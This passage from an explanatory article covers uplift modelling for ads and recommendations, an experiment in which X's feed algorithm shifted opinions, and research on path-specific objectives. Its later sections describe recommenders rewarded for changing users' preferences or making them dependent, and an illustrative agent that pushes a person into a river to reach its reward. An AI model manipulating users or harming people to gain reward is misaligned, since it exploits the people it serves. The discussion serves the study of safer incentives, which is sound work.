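Switching the algorithm on made people use X more and moved their opinions in a conservative direction. All five differences between the first two columns are statistically significant at the 5% level. Opinions shifted by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party didn't change. The shift in opinion seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample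 was too small to test this reliably.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of the five. These people had already been using it, so the result doesn't rule out an earlier effect on their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues make the same point about a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In that study, replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes, even though it changed what people saw and reduced their use of the platforms.

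They also found that the effect could outlast the algorithm, because people who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. The researchers compared the chronological feeds that participants had, or would have had, at the end of the experiment. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of those who had stayed chronological. Before the experiment, the content of people's feeds was unrelated to the group they were assigned to. Only 599 people ran the browser extension that recorded feeds in the final survey, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

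This comparison is a common-system test of the feeds, though people on the same system may still see different content. X showed everyone the newest posts from the accounts they followed, but their follow lists had changed. The algorithm may have introduced people to accounts they would always have liked, or made them like accounts they would once have ignored.

The experiment did not include a common-system test for opinions. Participants answered the final survey while still on their assigned feeds, so nobody knows whether those who switched to the algorithm would have kept their new views after switching back. The table gives indirect evidence that they would have. People who switched to the algorithm ended up close to those who had used it all along, and switching it off didn't move people's views back. However, people had chosen their original feeds, and those who prefer a chronological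 feed may also react differently to political posts. The results were similar when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they acknowledge that unrecorded traits could explain part of the pattern. Since the algorithmic feed was the default, some people who began on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithm before, which may have made the measured effect smaller.

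Dropouts are unlikely to explain the results. People who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7% compared with 20.9%), but the effects remained when the researchers allowed for this.

It is also unclear how much of the shift was a change in preferences. Ranking immigration or inflation as a priority is close to what people usually mean by a preference. Opinions about Zelensky or the Trump investigations depend more on factual claims, and the two groups had seen different claims for seven weeks. News organisations' posts were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed, while activists' posts were 27% more common.

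Nothing in the experiment suggests that X's algorithm chose posts because they would change people's opinions. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so a system that selects posts for the responses they get would have picked many of them anyway. The ranking formula Twitter had published a few months earlier scores each post by the responses it is predicted to get, not by what the reader will think or want afterwards. The company could still have favoured versions of the algorithm that raised long-run use by changing users, but the experiment couldn't test that.

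### Reading the results together

No single measurement identifies a preference change, but combining measurements can rule out most alternative explanations. The table below assumes the company assigned people at random before exposure began, except in the row about late holdouts. "Afterwards" means the stage when everyone gets the same system, and "stated preferences" means the answers people give at that stage.

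Real results may combine several rows. At LinkedIn, people's responses to ads and the mix of people using the feed both changed. The X experiment can't be placed in one row, because it measured opinions only during exposure.

| Difference during exposure | Difference afterwards, same system | Stated preferences | Who left | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, though the treated group acts often | None | Same | Same in both groups | Selection: these people would have acted anyway |
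| None or small, with a holdout that began late | None | Same | Same since the holdout began | Selection or earlier persuasion; only an earlier holdout can tell |
| More actions | None | Same | Same in both groups | Reminder, convenience or prominence, with no lasting change |
| More actions | Fewer for a while, then none | Same | Same in both groups | Actions brought forward |
| More actions | More, but not when everyone chooses from an identical list | Same | Same in both groups | Changed follow lists, settings or personalisation |
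| More actions | More, until both groups have the same information | Same once informed | Same in both groups | Information |
| More actions | More, but not when the layout changes | Same | Same in both groups | Habit |
| More actions | More, with identical options and information, and still there months later | Changed in the same direction | Same in both groups | Preference change |
| Higher ratings | No difference in choices | Changed only while the prediction is on screen | Same in both groups | Anchoring |
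| More actions per remaining user, but not per person assigned | The same pattern | Same when those who left are included | More in the treated group | User-base shift |
| More or fewer actions | Fewer | Lower opinion of the ads or the service | Same, or more in the treated group | Learned avoidance |

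## Training for extra actions, and the risk it brings

Training rewards a system for showing ads to people who would have bought anyway, because it counts every purchase after an ad as a success. A company can instead reward the system only for purchases that the ads cause. This requires an uplift model, which predicts how much an ad changes each user's probability of buying, rather than the probability itself.

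### Predicting a difference

The simplest uplift model starts from a randomised experiment. The company trains one model on the treated people to predict how likely each kind of person is to act, and a second on the holdout. For each new user, it subtracts the second prediction from the first, and it treats the users with the largest differences. Yang, Liu and Huang (2026), in *Evaluating Uplift Modeling under Structural Biases*, compare this method, the T-learner, with eight others. One of them, the S-learner, trains a single model on everybody, with the treatment as an input, and uses it to predict what each user would do with and without the treatment. That model may give the treatment almost no weight, though, because an ad usually affects what people buy much less than their own habits do.

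The X-learner estimates each person's unobserved outcome. Suppose the holdout model predicts that people of a certain kind have a 20% chance of buying without the ad. A person of that kind who sees the ad and buys gets a value of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and one who sees it and doesn't buy gets −0.2. If 25 of every 100 buy, the values average 0.05, which is the correct uplift of 5 percentage points. The method does the reverse for people in the holdout, then trains further models to predict these values from people's traits.

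Without random assignment, the subtraction would mix the ad's effect with differences in how often each group would have acted anyway, as in the comparisons that overstated the effects of Facebook's ads.

### Scoring a ranking of people

Nobody can check an uplift prediction for one person, because each person is either treated or not. A Qini curve checks the order in which a model ranks people. The analyst takes everyone in a randomised experiment, treated or not, and sorts them by predicted uplift. At each point down the list:

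height of the curve = purchases by treated people so far − purchases by holdout people so far × (treated people so far / holdout people so far)

This estimates how many extra sales the ad produced among the treated people ranked so far. It works because the treated and untreated people near the top of the list differ only by chance.

Suppose the shoe shop tests its ad on 2,000 people from each of its three groups (loyal, undecided and lapsed customers) and holds out half of each. An uplift model ranks the undecided first, while a model of who will buy ranks loyal customers first. With the purchase rates from the earlier example, the curves have these heights:

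| People counted | Ranked by uplift | Ranked by chance of buying | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2,000 | 40 | 10 | 18 |
| First 4,000 | 50 | 50 | 37 |
| All 6,000 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Every ranking's curve ends at 55, because treating everyone gives the same result in any order. The Qini coefficient is the area between a ranking's curve and the line for random order. If each group is one unit wide, the coefficient is 35 for the uplift ranking and 5 for the ranking by chance of buying.

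The formula scales the holdout up to the size of the treated group, which makes the curve noisy when the holdout is small. With 1,000 treated people and a holdout of 100, one chance purchase in the holdout lowers the curve by ten sales.

Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters. They took the traits of 64,000 real customers and simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effects. Then they ranked nine types of uplift model by the true average effect among the 30% of people each model put first, and checked whether scores computed from observable data gave the same order. When treatment was assigned at random, the rank correlation was 0.48 for the Qini coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement. It was 1.00 for a simpler score, the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated people in the top 30%. When people's traits strongly influenced who got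 the treatment, the correlation fell to 0.23 for the Qini coefficient and 0.48 for the simpler score. These figures come from simulations on one data set. Yang and colleagues recommend using several scores together.

They also found that more accurate predictions about individuals don't always lead to better choices of whom to treat. With random assignment, a neural network called Dragonnet had the second-largest errors in its individual estimates, but the 30% of people it ranked highest had a slightly larger average effect than any other method's top 30%.

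### Why effects are harder to learn than responses

In the shop's test, 210 of the 1,000 loyal customers who see the ad make a purchase. That 21% rate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so the shop knows the rate fairly well. To estimate the ad's effect, it must subtract the holdout's 20% rate, which has its own error. The difference is 1 point, with a standard error of 1.8 points. To reduce that error to half a point, the shop would need about 13,000 loyal customers in each group.

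Many effects are far smaller. eBay adds short messages to listings, such as how many of the item have sold in the past day. *Stageboost* (Singhal, Mandelbrod and colleagues, 2026) puts the effect of choosing one message over another at around one extra purchase per 10,000 views. If 2% of views end in a purchase, measuring this effect with a standard error half its size takes about 16 million views of each message.

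Standard uplift methods worked less well for eBay, partly because the effects were so small. The researchers had eBay show eligible messages at random for two weeks, then trained one model on the results in two stages. The model first learned who buys what, and then which messages help, with extra weight on the messages so that they would affect its predictions. It picks the message with the highest predicted chance of a purchase. This works because the shopper and the item are the same whichever message appears, so every option has the same baseline. Ranking people by the same score would favour those who were already likely to buy.

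### Spotify's two predictions

Spotify's home page has a slot for recommended music and podcasts. The system that fills it predicts how likely a listener is to play something after seeing it recommended, so it favours showing a new album to fans who would have found it anyway. In *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) added a second prediction of how likely the listener is to play it without the recommendation. They trained this second prediction on data from an existing holdout, in which Spotify randomly withholds some recommendations. One neural network makes both predictions and splits only at the end.

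Subtracting the chance of a play without the recommendation from the chance with it would normally give the uplift, but Spotify counts the two outcomes over different periods. It counts a treated listener's play only if it comes within minutes or hours of the recommendation, but counts a holdout listener's play if it comes within two days of when the recommendation would have appeared. Suppose a recommendation raises the chance of playing an album within two days from 10% to 15%, but only 8% of the listeners who see it play the album within the first few hours. Subtracting would give an uplift of 8% − 10% = −2 percentage points, although the actual two-day uplift is 5 points.

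Counting plays over the same two days in both groups would fix this, but Spotify would still start the holdout's records when its servers choose a recommendation and the treated group's when the app displays one. The two counts differ by about 30%, so the holdout includes people who wouldn't have seen the recommendation anyway. Google's ghost-ad researchers warned against the same mismatch.

Vlontzos and colleagues therefore use the predictions separately. Spotify shows a recommendation only if:

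chance of a play with the recommendation ≥ θ₁, and chance of a play without it ≤ θ₀

Lowering θ₀ withholds more recommendations, and setting it to 1 turns off the second condition. The researchers describe this backwards in their commentary on the formula.

They tested the rule on millions of listeners for two weeks. Compared with listeners given the same new model with only the first condition, those given both conditions saw 7.1% fewer recommendations (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 7.2%) and spent 0.37% less time on recommended content (interval 0.86% less to 0.21% more). A third group kept Spotify's existing system, but the published results don't compare its listening with the other two groups'.

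Losing less than 1% of listening is worthwhile if Spotify has better uses for the freed slots, but the small loss doesn't show that the model picked the right recommendations to withhold. If recommendations caused only 5% of the listening to recommended content, withholding a random 7.1% of them would reduce listening by about 0.36%, almost exactly what Spotify observed. Withholding random recommendations from another group would show whether the model did better than chance.

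The researchers infer that about 93% of the existing system's recommendations were already incremental and that the rule removed the other 7%. This doesn't follow, because they had set the cut-offs beforehand to reduce recommendations by a target amount without losing too much listening. With a stricter target, the rule might have withheld 20%, and by the same reasoning only 80% would have been incremental. The rule also allows recommendations to anyone whose chance of playing the album unprompted is below the cut-off, θ₀. If θ₀ were 40%, a recommendation to someone with a 30% chance would count as incremental, even if the listener ignored it and it added no listening.

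The new model's predictions of plays after a recommendation also matched actual plays more closely than the existing system's. The Spotify researchers think the model learned from the holdout data to separate how much a listener likes the music from how much the recommendation matters. Simply having more data may also have helped.

### What the causal model added at LinkedIn

Wei and colleagues tested a new way of choosing which of LinkedIn's own marketing messages members see in their feeds. For eight weeks, a random half of the members got the old system, which used predicted responses to pick each campaign's audience and again to decide which messages to show. The other half got the new policy, which raised the company's measure of long-term value by 7.20% (p = 0.041, 95% confidence interval 0.31% to 14.09%).

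Random assignment makes this a fair test of the whole policy, but the policy changed several things at once. It replaced predicted responses with predicted uplift and assigned messages across all campaigns together, within limits on budgets and how often members see messages. It also experimented with messages whose effects were uncertain, and it could send nothing if no message seemed likely to help. The researchers say their result measures the whole policy, so it can't show how much of the gain came from predicting uplift.

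They did separate two of the changes in a simulation. It used a public data set of more than 400,000 users, to which they added prices and business limits. The table gives the average return per person after costs.

| | Highest score wins | Assigned within limits |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted response | $0.31 | $0.39 |
| Predicted uplift | $0.37 | $0.46 |

Predicting uplift added 6 or 7 cents, and assigning messages within limits added 8 or 9 cents. The margins of error range from 13 to 20 cents, so both gains could be due to chance. With perfect predictions, limits could never increase the return, so the second gain suggests prediction errors or noise in the results.

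The live system's uplift predictions may also partly reflect selection. To build the training data, the researchers picked a random past date for each member, recorded whether any marketing reached the member in the following week, and looked for purchases after that. Active members are more likely to see messages and may buy more anyway. The model adjusts only for recorded differences between members, a method that left large errors when researchers tried it at Facebook. LinkedIn's deliberate experimentation should make later data more reliable.

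LinkedIn could isolate the effect of the uplift predictions by adding a group that has the same assignment system and experimentation but uses predicted responses instead. Spotify's middle group isolated its second condition in much the same way.

One result suggests that some traits may help predict who will buy without helping predict whom marketing will influence. When the researchers removed a set of member traits, the model's score for predicting purchases fell from 0.857 to 0.826, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its uplift ranking did not get worse in the basic version, although it did slightly in a version that also experimented. But this check used LinkedIn's ordinary records, so selection could affect it too.

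### Meta's incremental attribution

Meta offers advertisers a setting called incremental attribution. Meta's standard settings credit an ad with purchases that people make within a set time of seeing it, which Social Media Today gives as one to seven days. According to PPC Land's account of a 2025 Meta white paper, the newer setting uses a model trained on past randomised experiments to direct ads towards purchases that would not have happened without them.

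Meta calls those experiments lift studies. The example in Meta's developer guide, *Lift Study*, puts 90% of people in the treatment group and 10% in the control group. Fred Leach, a vice president at Meta, said in AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data* that the system had already learned from thousands of past campaigns. An advertiser can therefore use it without withholding ads from anyone.

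Meta reports that advertisers who tested the setting gained an average of 46% more incremental conversions than with their usual campaigns. The figure comes from 37 lift studies between July and October 2024. Lift studies are the right kind of test, but Meta has an interest in the result because it sells the ads, and the average doesn't show how much results varied between advertisers. One gain of 200% and three losses of 5% would also average about 46%.

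PPC Land also describes a test by the make-up brand Laura Geller in which the best version of the setting earned 3.3 times the incremental return of the usual campaign. This is the best result from a case Meta chose to publish, so typical gains may be smaller. An advertiser can test whether the setting works for its own products by running the same comparison, with a separate holdout for each version.

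### A reward for influence

A system rewarded only for extra purchases gets nothing for targeting people who would buy anyway. This avoids wasted effort, but it also means the system is rewarded only when it changes what people do.

Suppose the shop has two ads for undecided customers. One tells them that the price has fallen and adds 4 sales per 100 people. The other makes them ashamed of their old shoes and adds 5. A system trained to maximize extra sales will choose the second. A system trained to maximize all sales might never have advertised to undecided customers, because ads shown to loyal customers would be credited with more sales.

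Influence can be harmless or welcome. The students who filed their aid forms on time because of a reminder were influenced, and presumably many were glad of it. Uplift counts the extra action the same way whether the treatment informed people, saved them effort, hurried them or changed what they wanted.

How far a system can exploit this depends on what it controls. A system that chooses only who sees a fixed ad can only find the people the ad works on, while one that also chooses or writes the message can look for the message that sways each person most.

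eBay's system chooses among messages, some of which stress scarcity or urgency. "Last one available" is useful information if it is true, and it may also rush a shopper into buying. The model learns only that the message raises purchases. In the live test, total sales rose by 0.08% (±0.28%), which could be chance. Sales of parts and accessories rose by 0.58% (±0.50%), and the average price of items sold in that category rose by 0.41% (±0.38%). Singhal and colleagues think the messages helped people discover more valuable items, but people who felt hurried into spending more would produce the same figures. The researchers acknowledge that such messages may affect users' autonomy. They say they monitor whether the messages are valid, how different groups of buyers fare and what happens after purchases.

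Whether the reward favours lasting changes depends on when the holdout begins. In the earlier example of a year of running-shoe ads, if the company chooses the holdout this month, the system gets no further credit for people whom past ads persuaded. If it chose the holdout before the first ad, the system gets credit for their purchases every month. An early holdout therefore measures persuasion better and, if the company also uses it for training, rewards lasting persuasion more.

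A system that optimizes for future uplift could also gain by making people dependent on it. Suppose a listener has a 60% chance of playing a new album without a recommendation and a 70% chance with one, an uplift of 10 points. If months of good recommendations lead her to stop looking for music herself, her chance without one might fall to 20%. The uplift would then be 50 points, although she would play no more new albums than before. None of the tests at Spotify, LinkedIn or eBay measured whether this happened, or whether people's preferences changed.

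Some researchers estimate effects in order to change people's interests. *Proactive Recommendation in Social Networks* (2024) uses causal inference to steer users towards chosen items. In its example, a user ignores a video that the service shows him directly, so the service shows it to his neighbours in the network, and this changes his interests.

### Leaving changed preferences out of the score

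A company could try to reward the extra actions that come from better service and give no credit for those that come from changed preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to do this, using what researchers call a causal influence diagram. Such a diagram shows a system's decisions, its rewards and everything in between, with arrows from causes to effects. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use these diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to control. For a recommender, the main paths are:

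- recommendation → click today
- recommendation → loyalty → later visits → later clicks
- recommendation → preferences → later clicks

A system can have an incentive to control anything on a path from its decision to its reward. All three paths end in clicks, so ordinary training can reward the system for changing preferences. Farquhar and colleagues remove the arrow into preferences, along with any indirect route, such as more frequent visits that change what people like. They then score each recommendation as if that reduced diagram were true:

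score = expected clicks if the service makes this recommendation but preferences develop as they would after a default recommendation

Take the earlier news service, where each partisan article makes the user more likely to click on the next. With mild articles as the default, the new score holds the chance of a click on a partisan article at its starting value. The expected clicks over ten visits are:

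| | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Always mild | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Always partisan, starting at 20% | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Always partisan, starting at 45% | 6.55 | 4.5 |

If the partisan chance starts at 20%, the path-specific score stops the system from giving up early clicks to change the user. But if it starts at 45%, the system still shows partisan articles and the user still changes. Carroll and colleagues' proposed penalty would lower the system's score for that change, whereas the path-specific score only withholds credit for it.

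The same idea could apply to uplift. If an ad adds 6 sales per 100 people, 4 through information and 2 through changed wants, the system would get credit only for the first 4. A company would first have to find out which sales came from information and which from changed wants.

It would also have to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways: simulate how preferences would develop under a system the designers trust, use a simple rule for how preferences normally develop, or hold them fixed. Simulation is the most principled, but it requires a good model of users.

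They illustrate the result with an agent that earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns it 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The new score is calculated as if the person were still standing there, whatever the agent does, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, even if its own random mistake caused the fall. Similarly, a recommender could respond when a user becomes interested in politics independently, but it could also exploit a change it had caused unintentionally.

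### What the method assumes

The researchers tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' recommendation simulation. They modified how population-based training chose which recommenders to copy, so that changes in users' preferences no longer improved a recommender's score. In 100 runs of each version, users' preferences changed more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. All three kinds of default worked about equally well and added less than 15% to the training time.

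Preferences still changed, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some change, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics. The user base also kept shifting as fast as before, because the researchers considered building loyalty acceptable and left its effect in the score.

The method is therefore safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning that a system not trying to change them is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable because people are influenced from many directions. The experiment on X gives reason to doubt this, because seven weeks of the algorithmic feed shifted opinions with no sign that the algorithm was trying to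 shift them.

The designers must also know what affects what, be able to observe preferences at least partly, and decide which changes to those preferences should earn the system no credit. That last decision is an ethical one. If they exclude too few changes, the system can still influence users in harmful ways, but excluding too many means it gets no credit for helping someone discover a new interest.

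Experiments can't measure the score beyond a single step. Suppose a user watches a political video that changes her views and also introduces her to a channel, which leads her to visit more often. The score should include clicks that come from the extra visits but exclude those that come from her new views. Experimenters can withhold the video, but they can't show it to her and block only one of its effects. Estimating the score therefore requires a simulation or further assumptions about users, and errors in either could give the system credit for changes the designers meant to exclude.

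*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes removing an incentive from hiding it, for instance by training a system on an inaccurate model in which it has no effect on certain parts of the user's mind. By that definition, a path-specific score hides the incentive, because changing users would still produce more clicks. The company could bring the incentive back without noticing if it trains several versions with the new score and then launches whichever adds the most actions in a long test against a holdout, because that may be the version that changed its users most.
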